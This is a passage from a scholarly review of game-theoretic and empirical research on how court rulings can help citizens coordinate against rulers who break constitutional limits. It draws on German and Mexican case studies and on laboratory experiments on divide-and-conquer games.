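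The limit applies to the single round. In the repeated game, restraint and permanent divide and conquer are both equilibria, so a ruling could help a country settle on restraint. McAdams adds that when people face the same situation many times, a legal label can create new equilibria as well as pick out an existing pattern, because it lets people adopt strategies they could not have followed before. For example, two groups that disagree about which acts are transgressions cannot coordinate on "challenge every transgression", but both can follow "challenge whatever the court condemns". Even so, B must have something to fear later on, and a court cannot create that vulnerability by telling B that the ruler has wronged A.

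### Why an autocrat might want to be judged

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2008), describes a ruler who, unlike the one in Weingast's game, would not want the courts abolished. Myerson's leader wants to seize and hold an island that yields a steady revenue. To win battles he needs captains, who bear a cost each time they fight and do so only because he promises them an income afterwards. But once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money. If the captains foresee this, they will not fight for him.

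How much a leader can credibly promise his captains depends on who finds out when he cheats. Myerson calls a leader absolute if he deals with each captain separately. A cheated captain can withdraw his own support, but the others neither see what happened nor react to it, so the leader can cut his payroll quietly and keep the rest of his army. The captains know this, which limits how large a force he can recruit. Myerson proves that such a leader would always be better off if he could commit to keeping more captains than absolutism allows.

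He can do so by gathering his captains in one place. This "court" is a royal court rather than a court of law, but Myerson treats it as a tribunal in which the leader's supporters jointly judge how he treats them. All the captains hear a complaint from any one of them, and they may infer even from an unexplained absence that something is wrong. Myerson supposes that a single complaint moves everyone into a "distrustful equilibrium", in which no captain expects payment and none will fight. Even captains whom the leader has not yet cheated desert him, because they expect the others to desert and do not want to be on the losing side.

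Myerson's equations show how strong this check is. A leader who stops paying keeps the whole revenue until the next challenger arrives, and then falls. If *r* is the rate at which he discounts the future, λ the expected number of challengers a year and *w* his chance of winning each battle with his captains' support, he does better to keep his promises as long as the share of revenue he has promised is no larger than

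λ*w* / (*r* + λ).

A leader can credibly promise his captains 40 per cent of his revenue if the discount rate is 5 per cent, a challenger arrives every five years on average and the odds in battle are even. If a challenger comes only once in twenty years, the figure falls to 25 per cent. The captains can punish a leader only by deserting him in the next battle, so the threat matters less to one who expects a long peace.

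Applied to courts, this reasoning implies that a judgment restrains a ruler only if it reaches people whose support the ruler will soon need. These people may be few, and they may not care about anyone else's rights, since the captains live on taxes from the rest of the island and would not desert over a farmer's complaint. Myerson calls the captains' expectations of their leader a personal constitution and argues that every other constitution depends on something like it. This plausibly explains how rulers come to accept any limits at all, but not how those limits came to protect people outside the ruler's circle.

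### Three conditions for a constitution that lasts

Weingast returned to this question with Sonia Mittal in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* (2010). They point out that most new constitutions fail, and they set out three conditions for one that lasts. The limit condition is that the constitution must lower the stakes of politics by protecting what matters most to people with the power to overthrow it. Otherwise a group that fears the government may support a coup, as happened in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973. The consensus condition is that citizens must have focal points that let them act together against violations. The third condition, which they call adaptive efficiency, is that the country must be able to revise its rules and institutions when circumstances change, while still meeting the first two.

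They argue that the US Supreme Court helps meet all three, and that its opinions create new focal points. A constitution written in 1787 does not specify whether a president may do something nobody had thought of then, and citizens left to themselves would draw the line in different places. The Court can pick one of several defensible lines and announce it. Its choice stands out because its interpretations bind every other American court, so citizens hear only one final answer to each question.

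But not every ruling can serve as a focal point. Mittal and Weingast describe a "deferential" Court that stays fairly close to public opinion because it fears retaliation. American politicians have abolished courts, added friendly judges, taken away jurisdiction and ignored orders. A Court that stays near the middle of public opinion avoids this and lowers the stakes for as many people as possible, provided that most people are near the middle. Citizens are also more likely to rally behind a ruling that they value and expect others to value.

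A court that always followed the majority could not protect a minority that the majority was being paid to abandon, the situation in which citizens find it hardest to coordinate. Mittal and Weingast partly acknowledge this tension in the account. They accept that the Court must sometimes overrule elected officials against the prevailing majority's wishes, and that the more it defers, the less able it is to move focal points when circumstances change. They offer their history to illustrate the theory, not to test it.

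### What citizens need from the institution that judges

Suppose the ruler robs A but neither robs nor bribes B. B must decide whether to bear the burden of challenging the ruler on A's behalf. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, studied this choice in a market with no police. Two buyers, A and B, buy from the same seller in every period and pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering badly. The buyers' only remedy is to boycott the seller for one period, which deters the seller only if both buyers join.

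For example, suppose the price is 10, proper delivery costs the seller 5.5, and everyone values next period's money at nine-tenths of today's. The seller saves 5.5 by cheating A. If only A boycotts, the seller loses a later profit of 4.5, worth 4.05 today, and still gains by cheating. If B boycotts too, the loss rises to 8.1 in today's money, which is more than the seller saved.

Two things can prevent the joint boycott, the first of which is disagreement about what counts as cheating. Each buyer bases its view of what the seller owes it on its own business and past dealings, so the other buyer cannot easily work out that view. Hadfield and Weingast therefore introduce an institution that uses public reasoning to classify each delivery as wrongful or not, so that everyone can know the answer and know that others know it. Village elders, a merchants' guild or the US Supreme Court could serve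 as this institution.

The second obstacle is that B loses a period's trade by punishing the seller for wronging A. Hadfield and Weingast criticise earlier theories for assuming that people will act once they can coordinate. In their model, B joins the boycott to show that the arrangement is still worthwhile for B. If B stayed out, A and the seller would conclude that joint punishment had ended, and B would have no protection when the seller wronged B.

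B will reason like this only if it expects the institution to treat its future complaints as seriously as A's present one. Hadfield and Weingast use this condition to derive features that people usually associate with the rule of law. The rules must be general and impersonal, because B has no interest in defending a system that protects only A or follows the whims of one judge. They must be stable, so that B can use what the institution condemns today as a guide to what it will condemn when B is the victim. The institution must also be open, meaning that B can bring it a new kind of complaint and have a chance of getting it recognised. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) also includes clarity and universality.

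One experiment McAdams cites gives some independent support for generality. Pairs of players could split their winnings 7–3, 5–5 or 3–7, but got nothing unless they both chose the same split. When an arbiter recommended the same unequal split in all six rounds, more than half of the players ignored the advice and stuck to equal shares. When the arbiter favoured each side in turn, all of them eventually followed the advice. Players accepted an unfavourable recommendation if they could expect the next one to favour them.

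Even an institution with all these qualities could fail against divide and conquer, because the model does not let the seller offer B a discount to keep buying. Hadfield and Weingast also do not claim to know how to create such an institution where none exists. They note that donors have spent decades and large sums helping poor countries copy the courts and constitutions of rich ones, mostly with disappointing results. They think the rule of law is an equilibrium that depends on what people expect of one another as well as on institutions, so importing the institutions is not enough.

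### Can a court afford to be unpopular?

Law's theory has much in common with Mittal and Weingast's, but the two imply opposite advice for judges about unpopular rulings. Law argued that a court may gain power when the government obeys a widely disliked ruling, because everyone sees that the court can prevail without public approval and expects it to prevail again. This contradicts the usual view that a court uses up goodwill whenever it defies the public. McAdams's argument about reputation leads to a conclusion similar to Law's. Mittal and Weingast, however, hold that unpopular decisions do not create focal points at all.

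Part of the conflict disappears once we consider why people dislike a ruling. A focal point can work without being popular, as in Schelling's parachutist example, but it must be better than a failure to coordinate. McAdams borrows another of Schelling's examples, the white line down the middle of a road. Drivers will respect a line somewhat off-centre, but not one that leaves a lane too narrow for a car. Suppose B thinks judges have set the limits on emergency powers too tightly, but fears a ruler with no limits more. B dislikes the ruling but still has a reason to defend it. But if the ruling would return to A property that B now enjoys, B gains from the ruler's defiance. Polls that ask only whether people approve of a decision would not distinguish these two cases.

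The examples that Mittal and Weingast take from the legal scholar Barry Friedman do not settle the matter. In McCulloch v. Maryland (1819) the Supreme Court read Congress's powers broadly, which alarmed several states and led some of them towards non-compliance. That fits the view that unpopular rulings are weak. In Bush v. Gore (2000) the Court intervened in a disputed presidential election. This troubled many people, but the public quickly deferred, and within a year the Court again had high support in both parties. Mittal and Weingast cite the case to show how firmly established the Court had become as the source of focal points, but it fits Law's argument at least as well. It is less informative about whether courts can restrain governments, because the loser was a candidate who chose to concede.

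Law's process also needs a first success, which the theory does not guarantee. A government might obey an early unpopular ruling for other reasons, such as habit or a wish to reassure lenders, and citizens might then come to expect obedience in more serious cases. But if it defies the ruling and nobody reacts, everyone learns that the court can be ignored. An unpopular judgment can therefore strengthen a court or expose its weakness. Judges who understand this will avoid rulings they expect the government to defy, so a record of steady compliance overstates the court's power.

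The remaining disagreement is about how often the gamble succeeds, which depends on whether people will insist that the government obey a ruling they dislike. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, suggests that one possible reason politicians respect courts is that large parts of the public may regard courts as legitimate and expect officials to comply even with unpopular decisions. Law is probably right where that attitude is common, but Mittal and Weingast's advice is safer where people judge each ruling by its result.

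In *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review*, Landau (2017) found two contradictory traditions on whether courts need support from the public or other outside groups. Some scholars treat outside support as a substitute for courts. For example, they argue that American judges need not defend the states against Congress, because senators already have reason to do so. Others, mostly social scientists who study rights, treat the two as complements and argue that judges achieve little without allies in politics and society. Landau concludes that both can be right, and that the type of case does not neatly determine which view applies. Courts achieve most with a moderate level of outside support, because a ruling is futile with too little and redundant with too much.

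In the two-group game, a ruling changes what citizens do only if it moves each group's estimate of the chance that the other will resist across the threshold for joining in. Suppose that threshold is 1/6. If each group already puts the chance at 1/2, both will resist without a ruling. If a ruling would raise the estimate from 1/100 to 1/10, neither will resist even with one. Cuellar (2019) makes a compatible argument about the United States, where courts' interpretations are said to help people coordinate around ideals that limit abuses of power, but constitutional safeguards to make little sense apart from the norms and institutional capacity around them.

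Landau doubts that judges can always tell which situation they are in, but he thinks they have some power to change it. They can write a judgment that splits the government's coalition, help organise civic groups or appeal to supporters abroad. They can also define who stands to gain from a judgment, which affects how many people have a reason to defend it. In the two-group game, this would mean basing a ruling for A on a right that B also expects to need. But Mittal and Weingast observe that judges who fear retaliation sometimes use vague language or spread a decision over several cases, which may protect the court but leaves citizens less sure which line to defend.

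## Rulings that the public does not hear about, 2001–2016

A ruling can change what people expect of one another only if they hear about it, and many rulings attract little attention. Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, searched news archives for coverage of 231 cases that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided between 2000 and 2013. On average, a case received five articles in the month after the decision and fewer than one before it. The search found only articles that gave the official case number, so the real figures are higher, but most of these cases were probably never widely discussed across the country.

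Suppose a ruler ignores a court ruling in a country of 100 citizens. Resistance succeeds if at least 40 of them join in, and everyone who has heard of the ruling is willing to join if they expect at least 40 to turn out. If 60 have heard and know that 60 have heard, they turn out and the ruler loses. If only 30 have heard, there are too few to succeed. If 60 have heard but each believes that only 20 have, they all stay at home, although there are enough of them to win.

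That last failure could easily happen in a country where people get their news from different outlets. The 60 might be three groups of 20, each following its own outlet and assuming that the other outlets ignored the story. A pollster who asked people whether they had heard of the ruling would find that 60 per cent had, but would miss the problem. More coverage in the same three outlets would not help, but a single broadcast that everyone knows to be popular might.

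### Governments that expect nobody to notice

In *Transparency and Judicial Deference*, the political scientist Georg Vanberg (2004) names two sources of pressure on legislators who would rather not carry out a ruling. One is public support for the court. The other, which he calls transparency, is the chance that enough citizens will notice if the legislators evade it.

Whether a government gains from evading a ruling depends on how likely voters are to notice and how much they care about the court. In an invented example, a government gains 2 by evading a ruling and would lose 10 at the next election if voters noticed, so it does better to evade whenever the chance of their noticing is below one in five. If voters cared less about the court and the loss were only 4, the government would do better to evade whenever that chance was below one in two. Judges lose authority when a government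 gets away with evasion, so they have reason to consider these odds before they rule. In Vanberg's theory, they are bolder when the court is popular and the case is easy to follow, and they tend to defer when few people would notice defiance.

Vanberg's voters do not need common knowledge of a ruling. Someone who votes against the government in a secret ballot risks nothing by being in a minority, so 60 citizens who each thought that only 20 had heard about the ruling could still vote the government out. They would stay at home only if resistance were dangerous or burdensome for a small group. Evidence that publicity helps courts in a secure democracy therefore supports the claim that people must hear about rulings, but does little to show whether they must also know that others have heard.

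German governments seldom defy the court openly, but they have avoided its rulings in less visible ways. In one of Vanberg's examples, retold by Krehbiel, the court held in 1980 that the tax treatment of civil servants' pensions violated the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The government set up a committee and cited the subject's complexity, but about twelve years later it had still not passed a new law. When civil servants complained again, the court dismissed the complaint and found the delay not unreasonable. Few voters could have said what the ruling required or noticed that the government had not complied.

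Bavaria's response to a 1995 ruling against compulsory crucifixes in classrooms fits the theory less well. The state government first announced that it would defy the court, then passed a law that kept the crucifix as the default. A crucifix could be removed only if a parent or pupil objected, and even then local officials had wide discretion to look for a compromise. The ruling was famous and easy to understand, but many Bavarians disliked it, and public attention helps a court only if enough of those paying attention want the government to obey.

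Germany's constitutional court has broad support nationally. In four surveys between 1982 and 1993, 73 to 85 per cent of Germans said they trusted it, compared with 44 to 74 per cent for the federal parliament. A member of parliament told Vanberg, in an interview reported in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, that in a serious confrontation with the court "one could easily get a bloody nose".

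Vanberg also analysed the court's published decisions on statutes from 1983 to 1995. The court was more likely to strike down a law after a public hearing, and also when the policy was simple, such as a rule of family law rather than a tax. Krehbiel later extended the data to 2013. The court was still more likely to strike down a law after a hearing, but simplicity no longer predicted its rulings and had an estimated effect close to zero. Simplicity may still matter indirectly, since hearings are more common in simple cases.

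### How judges look for an audience

A hearing gives reporters an event to cover, and the German court can often choose whether to hold one. It did so in 18 per cent of the 613 cases Krehbiel collected in which it had that choice. He argued that judges hold hearings when they fear the government will evade their ruling and think that publicity would help. He treated a government brief defending the law as a sign of this risk, reasoning that a government that does not defend a law in court is unlikely to fight for it after losing. The estimates below allow for other differences between the cases.

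| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Court holds a hearing | Government defends the law / does not | 17% / 6% |
| Court holds a hearing on a law the government defends | Simple policy / complex policy | 25% / 12% |
| Court holds a hearing on a law the government defends | Citizen's complaint / other type of case | 24% / 11% |
| Court strikes down a law the government defends | After a hearing / without one | 58% / 35% |

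In the 231 cases with press data, decisions that followed a hearing also received about 90 per cent more coverage than the others. Reporters might have been more interested in those cases from the start, so Krehbiel compared coverage before the court had announced any hearing and found no statistically significant difference. But there was only about one early article for every four cases, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The estimated early gap was proportionally larger than the gap after the decision, though much less certain.

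The gap between 58 and 35 per cent may also have other explanations. Judges may hold hearings because they already suspect that a law is unconstitutional and want to question the government about it. Krehbiel controlled for the opinions of lower courts, the balance of outside briefs, the party in government and which of the court's two chambers heard the case, but controls like these cannot capture the judges' first impressions.

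Krehbiel's theory makes a more specific prediction that, if judges hold hearings to prevent evasion, hearings should be associated with government defeats only when the government cares about the law. In the 127 cases where the government filed no brief, the relationship was indeed not statistically significant. However, Krehbiel's figures imply that only about nine of those 127 cases had hearings, and the estimated relationship was stronger in the 127 than in the rest. The data are compatible with judges using hearings against evasive governments, but they do not rule out the simpler explanation that judges hold hearings on doubtful laws. They also record only what the court did, not whether the government then complied.

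Mexico's Supreme Court sought publicity more directly, through press releases. *When Judges Go Public*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Staton, examined which constitutional decisions the court announced this way. The court was significantly more likely to publicise decisions that struck down a policy than decisions that upheld one. It was most likely to publicise decisions against important federal policies, which it struck down least often. This pattern is consistent with judges wanting the public to see their confrontations with a powerful government, but also with a press office only wanting to be useful to reporters, since a defeat for the president is news.

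Courts cannot fully control the attention they get. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) found that the German court was more likely to issue a press release about a decision that was hard to read. They also found that newspapers were less likely to report a decision when its press release was more readable, although they had expected the opposite.

Governments can also signal that they are prepared to defy the court. Schroeder's *Signalling Political Constraints on Constitutional Review*, a later model of the German court, considers policymakers who pursue a policy that conflicts with the court's earlier rulings even though doing so may harm them badly. Taking that risk makes their threat of non-compliance credible, and the court holds back. Krehbiel also expects judges to hold back when they doubt that the government would comply, but he thinks a hearing can sometimes make compliance likely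 enough for them to strike the law down. The judges' decision may depend on whether they think publicity would make defiance damaging enough to change the government's mind.

### Two Mexican rulings that everyone could follow

Staton (2004), in *Judicial Policy Implementation in Mexico City and Mérida*, objected that Vanberg's theory combines people's willingness and ability to punish a ruler who ignores a court into a single cost of defiance, even though people may be willing but unable. Staton compared two rulings that the national press covered heavily and that left little room for creative interpretation.

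In August 2000 the Supreme Court ordered President Ernesto Zedillo to give Congress the records of a bank rescue, which might reveal illegal funding of his party's 1994 election campaign. It gave him thirty days, and he ordered their release within hours. The following spring the court ordered Víctor Cervera, the governor of Yucatán, to accept a state electoral council that a federal tribunal had appointed. Cervera called the ruling more political than legal and missed the deadline for handing over the council's budget. He released the money about a month after the ruling and a month before the election.

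The court seems to have been about equally popular with both audiences. In December 2000, 50 per cent of Mexicans approved of it, and in May 2001, 52 per cent of people in Yucatán thought it had behaved well in the dispute with Cervera. Staton attributes the difference to what each man stood to lose. Zedillo's party had just lost the presidency for the first time in 71 years, and he wanted to be remembered as the president who made Mexico democratic. Cervera had no such reputation to protect, and most of his critics would have voted against his candidate anyway. About 73 per cent of his party's supporters approved of his conduct in the dispute, while 68 per cent of the main opposition party's supporters disapproved. Among likely voters who had not yet chosen a candidate, 59 per cent rated his conduct fair or better and 24 per cent rated it poor.

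With only two cases, Staton cannot rule out that Zedillo simply believed in obeying courts. The poll on Cervera was also taken a week after he released the money, so it may understate how angry voters were while he was delaying. The comparison does show that rulers can resist a simple, well-publicised order for a while, with little apparent political damage, if the people who object did not support them to begin with.

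Rulers also influence how the public sees a case. Zedillo had justified his refusal by citing banking secrecy law, which made it awkward to keep refusing once the highest court had settled the law. Cervera told voters that federal judges were attacking Yucatán's sovereignty, which gave his supporters a reason to see defiance as loyalty to the state. Such efforts can fail. In Staton's reading of Vanberg's study, the German chancellor Konrad Adenauer seemed to increase opposition to himself by trying to persuade the public that he could disobey the court.

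*Judicial Power and Strategic Communication in Mexico* (Staton 2010) argues that courts use public relations to make their conduct more visible and to build legitimacy, but that in some political settings they cannot achieve both. One plausible reason is that people who watch a court closely may also see it back down. A public profile also does not protect a court from its political opponents. *Mexico's Judicial Elections* (Judicature 2026) describes how a reform in 2024–25 replaced nearly all of Mexico's federal and state judges through popular elections and restructured the country's highest court.

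### Investors as the audience

A ruler may depend on a small group of people who follow its conduct for a living. Kelemen and Teo (2014), in *Law, Focal Points, and Fiscal Discipline*, argue that bond investors are such a group for American state governments. Every state except Vermont has some formal requirement to balance its budget. Courts almost never enforce these rules, yet most studies find that the rules reduce borrowing or make it cheaper. Poterba and Rueben (1997), in *State Fiscal Institutions and the U.S. Municipal Bond Market*, found that states with very strict rules against deficits paid 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points less interest than states with lax ones.

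Kelemen and Teo think politicians balance the budget because they fear investors, whereas the usual explanation is that they fear ending up in court. When a state breaks a clear rule, each investor can guess that others will hesitate to lend, and so demands a higher interest rate. A politician who foresees this keeps to the rule.

In their model, investors have two sources of information about a state's finances: their own research and a public signal that everyone sees. Each wants to lend to a sound state, but also to lend when others do, because a state that nobody else will finance may be unable to repay. Let π be the weight an investor puts on what others do, α the precision of the public signal and β the precision of private research. In equilibrium the investor's decision gives the public signal a weight of

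α / (α + β(1 − π)).

If the public signal and private research are equally precise, an investor who ignored everyone else would give each a weight of 1/2. An investor who cared equally about the state's finances and other investors (π = 1/2) would give the public signal a weight of 2/3, because it also helps predict what the others will do. That weight would rise to 8/9 if the signal were four times as precise as private research, and fall to 1/3 if it were only a quarter as precise. When the signal is vague, investors rely mainly on their own research and are less likely to move together. The model treats the budget rule itself as the public signal, which is slightly odd because a rule contains no information about any state's finances. News that a state has kept or broken the rule would make more sense as the signal.

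Kelemen and Teo (2013) tested the idea in an earlier version, *Law, Focal Points and Fiscal Discipline*, using 521 credit ratings of state bonds from the 1990s. They scored each state's clarity from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five budget practices, such as putting all spending in a single bill and using standard accounting principles. They took the strictness of each state's rule from an existing ten-point index. Where rules were strict, the estimated chance of a top rating rose from about 20 per cent at the lowest clarity to 75 per cent at the highest. Where rules were lax, it rose only from 24 to just under 36 per cent. Stricter rules did not improve ratings where clarity was low.

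These results are better evidence that clarity and strictness work together than that clarity matters instead of strictness. When Kelemen and Teo estimated the two effects separately, a typical difference in strictness between states had about four times the effect of a typical difference in clarity. Their coefficients for the combined effect imply that clarity improved ratings only where strictness was above about 7 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with the increase they report under lax rules.

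Another problem is that the five questions measure how openly a state budgets, not how clearly its balanced-budget rule is worded, and rating agencies may reward good bookkeeping for its own sake. The ratings are also the agencies' opinions, so they do not show investors coordinating with one another.

Kelemen and Teo also describe California in 2009, when a deadlocked legislature failed to pass a balanced budget and the state paid some of its bills with IOUs. Rating agencies downgraded the state, and the interest rate on its bonds exceeded the rate on top-rated bonds by a record 1.72 percentage points. The legislature soon passed a budget, and nobody talked of going to court, which counts against the theory that politicians feared judges. But lenders would avoid a state that had run out of cash even if it had no balanced-budget rule, so the episode does not show that the rule coordinated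 them.

The theory led Kelemen and Teo to doubt the European Union's Fiscal Compact of 2012, which required governments to write balanced-budget rules into national law and have national courts enforce them. The rules apply to a "structural" balance, adjusted for the business cycle, and allow departures in "exceptional circumstances". Kelemen and Teo's summary for the LSE (2014) points out that people can argue at length about whether a country has broken such a rule, so investors get no clear cue. The EU had also set up a permanent bailout fund, which gave investors less reason to react even to an obvious breach.

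Bond investors are more likely than voters to notice news, because they lose money if they miss it and can assume that their competitors have seen it. Acting on the news is also safer for them. An investor who sells a risky bond may be better off even if nobody else sells, whereas a citizen who protests alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. Like the captains in Myerson's model, however, investors protect only what matters to them. They might have read the German pension ruling more carefully than most voters did and still wanted the government to ignore it, because obeying it would have cost money.

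## Laboratory tests of joint resistance, 2007–2015

President Zedillo may have obeyed Mexico's Supreme Court in August 2000 because he feared the voters or because he believed in obeying courts, and nobody can repeat the event without the voters to find out which. Experimenters can run small-scale tests of this kind by paying volunteers to play Weingast's game and changing one rule at a time. Cason and Mui began this work in 2007 with strangers who played single rounds together, and then studied repeated play with 378 people in 42 sessions.

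Each session had nine students, from Purdue University in the United States or Monash University in Australia. Three always played the ruler and six always played citizens, in groups of one ruler and two citizens. The instructions never mentioned rulers, victims or resistance. The ruler, called "Person 1", picked one of four "earnings squares", which determined whether he or she attacked neither citizen, one or both. Each citizen then chose X or Y, one of which meant challenging the ruler. As set out earlier, a citizen got 8 if left alone, 2 if robbed and 9 if bribed, and a challenge cost 1. After each round, everyone in the group learned what the others had done.

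In the one-off version the groups changed every round, so nobody could build a relationship. In the repeated versions a group stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until the experimenter rolled an eight on an eight-sided die. In some sessions, after the ruler moved, each citizen sent the other a private, nonbinding message saying whether he or she intended to choose X or Y. The ruler knew about these messages but could not read them.

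### Attacks on two citizens and attacks on one

Rulers soon learned not to attack both citizens. Nearly half of all such attacks came in the first ten rounds, and the citizens jointly defeated 69 per cent of those. From then on, 95.5 per cent of transgressions were divide and conquer. When both citizens have been robbed and know it, they have little need for a judge to help them coordinate, because each needs only a one-in-six chance of the other's support to justify resisting.

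Resistance is harder when there are more victims and when it costs more. Ackert, Gillette and Rider (2011), in *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, gave each of 75 students 25 francs (five dollars) per round and let one person in every group of five demand the same sum from each of the other four. The four could pay into a resistance fund, and if it reached a known threshold, they did not have to meet the demand. They lost their contributions either way. They defeated 56 per cent of demands when the threshold was 13 francs and 33 per cent when it was 29. Part of that fall was sensible, because four people sharing 29 francs equally must pay more than 7 each, so a demand for 5 is not worth resisting.

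Divide and conquer was much more successful. The table gives Cason and Mui's results from round 21 onwards, when players knew the game well.

| How long groups lasted | Rulers transgressed, no messages | Rulers transgressed, messages | Citizens defeated divide and conquer, no messages | Citizens defeated divide and conquer, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
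| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die showed eight | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Some beneficiaries evidently acted on principle, since the 7.1 per cent would be zero if everyone cared only about money. Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith (2010) replicated the effect of messages in the one-off game and found further evidence of such motives. But too few beneficiaries acted on principle to raise the chance of defeat to the one in four that would deter a ruler.

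Repetition alone deterred transgression less than Weingast's argument suggests. The version with the die comes closest to his model, because nobody knows which round will be the last. A seven-in-eight chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 0.25 required for his trigger strategies. Yet rulers still transgressed 87.9 per cent of the time, a rate Cason and Mui could not distinguish statistically from that in the one-off game. Rulers transgressed less often in groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, although the differences among the repeated versions may be due to chance.

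The averages also mask large differences between sessions. In the version with the die and no messages, rulers transgressed in 40 per cent of rounds in one session and in every round in two others. The theory allows for either pattern but gives little help in predicting which one a group will reach.

### The ruler remembers too

Cason and Mui had pointed out that repetition also lets the ruler retaliate against beneficiaries who resist, which may partly explain why it had so little effect. Suppose a group will last eight rounds and the ruler begins by robbing A and paying B. If B takes the bribe every time, B ends with 72. Suppose instead that B joins A in a challenge in the first round, and the ruler responds by robbing B and paying A in the second. If A then stands by B, the ruler gives up and B ends with 62, so even successful resistance costs B 10. If A takes the bribe, B challenges alone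 once, then stops trying and ends with 20, which is 52 less than B would have earned by taking every bribe.

Many rulers in the experiment punished disloyalty. Cason and Mui looked at groups that played eight rounds, in which the ruler started with divide and conquer and transgressed in at least six rounds. When only the beneficiary resisted in the first round, the ruler switched to robbing that person in 8 of 9 cases. When both citizens resisted, the ruler made the same switch in 10 of 13.

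These counts leave out groups whose rulers soon gave up, so they overstate how often resistance brought retaliation. Across all the repeated versions, after a beneficiary resisted, rulers became more likely to change victims but also more likely to stop transgressing. In 30 of the eight-round groups, the ruler tried divide and conquer at least once and later settled on restraint. The beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those 30.

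The timing of resistance also fits this account better than it fits trigger strategies, under which rulers would never have attacked. Citizens resisted most at the start. In eight-round groups with messages, they defeated 26 per cent of divide-and-conquer attacks in the first three rounds and 11 per cent in the later ones. Selection explains some of that decline, because groups that had already won no longer faced attacks.

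The best evidence that fear of retaliation held beneficiaries back comes from six sessions in which the experimenters shuffled the two citizens' labels every round. The group stayed the same, but the ruler could no longer tell which citizen had resisted. Beneficiaries then challenged 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent when the ruler could identify them, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Since only the labels had changed, this fear must have been deterring many beneficiaries. Cason and Mui connect the result with a rule, recently introduced in China at the time, that required microblog users to verify their identities before posting.

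A court ruling gives a beneficiary no such cover, because the ruler can still see who acts on it.

### What the citizens' messages did

Messages reduced transgressions in every version of the game, though the evidence was weaker in the eight-round groups. In the combined results from all four versions, messages helped most when they came from the beneficiary.

| Who said they would resist | Cases | Both then did |
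|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Victim only | 1,107 | 2% |
| Beneficiary only | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Nearly three-quarters of the time, victims announced that they would resist, so their announcements gave beneficiaries little new information. A beneficiary's promise to resist was rarer and more informative. A beneficiary who wants to keep the bribe gains nothing by urging the victim to resist, so one who makes the promise probably means it. Messages also helped some victims avoid challenging alone. Only one citizen resisted in 28 to 42 per cent of attacks without messages, compared with 22 to 29 per cent with them.

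In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found that joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when citizens could write what they liked instead of sending only an X or a Y. The increase over no communication could be even larger. They attributed the increase mainly to free-form writing, and less to the extra chances to signal an intention. Perhaps a beneficiary who explains why the ruler's conduct is unfair is easier to believe than one who sends an X.

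These results lend some support to the idea that citizens need only find a way to act together, but less to the idea that courts can help them do so. In these experiments, the victim, A, learned from the promise about B, the one person whose help was necessary. A judge's announcement that the ruler had robbed A would help only if it made B more willing to resist, or made A believe that B was more willing.

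### Whether people follow a law that nobody enforces

McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tested whether law can work as a focal point without penalties. They asked 361 volunteers to imagine that someone had stolen their kitten and sold it to an innocent buyer called Morgan. Without seeing the other's answer, each side wrote down whether to insist on keeping the cat or give in. Some participants were told that an old court case favoured Morgan, and the rest were told that no court had ever decided the question. Either way, neither side could afford to sue and the police would not get involved.

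To separate the effect of a focal point from that of respect for the law, McAdams and Nadler varied what would happen if both sides insisted. In one version, the cat would vanish and might die, the worst outcome for both, so the best choice depended on what Morgan was likely to do. In the other, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away. The payoffs shown to participants made this better than surrendering the cat to Morgan, so insisting was the best choice whatever Morgan did. Respect for the law could influence participants in both versions, but a focal point could matter only in the first.

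They repeated the exercise with 92 law students and an imaginary contract negotiation, in which the law's default rule favoured the other side.

| Dispute | Insisted, no rule | Insisted, rule favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, best choice depends on Morgan | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, insisting always pays | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, best choice depends on the other side | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, insisting always pays | 90% | 78% |

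Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves a focal-point effect of 15 percentage points in the cat dispute and 18 in the contract dispute. Only the contract result was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the cat dispute about one time in eight. McAdams and Nadler had found a similar effect in 2005 in an abstract game played for real money, where a recommendation from another participant, or even from a mechanical spinner, changed what players chose.

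The people who always did better by insisting are the closest match to a beneficiary in a single round of Weingast's game, whose best choice also doesn't depend on what others do. The rule barely changed their behavior in the cat dispute, and its effect in the contract dispute was small enough to be chance. The theory predicts this result, which suggests that a court ruling would do little to persuade beneficiaries to help the victims of divide and conquer.

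In the cat dispute, 97 participants said they chose what they thought was deserved, and they paid almost no attention to the law, even when the cat might die. Many people feel that way about their own political side, so a ruling may affect them less than the averages suggest. The disputes also had only two parties, and a participant could avoid a clash by giving in to the other party. Citizens who answer a court's call to resist have to enter a clash.

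### Privileged players who did not react to the threat of overthrow

People are also less likely to follow a focal point that heavily favours one side. Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020), in *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?*, put students at the University of Bonn in groups of six and paired them at random each round. Each player chose whether to claim a prize or concede it. If one claimed and the other conceded, they received 10 and 1 respectively, but if both made the same choice, they received nothing. A lottery had ranked the six beforehand, and the screen showed each pair which of them should claim. Groups earned 47 per cent of what they could have earned by following this advice. The advice seems to have helped, since they would have averaged about 17 per cent if everyone had ignored it and played the game's mixed equilibrium. However, players at the bottom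 of the ranking often refused to accept 1 while a stranger got 10.

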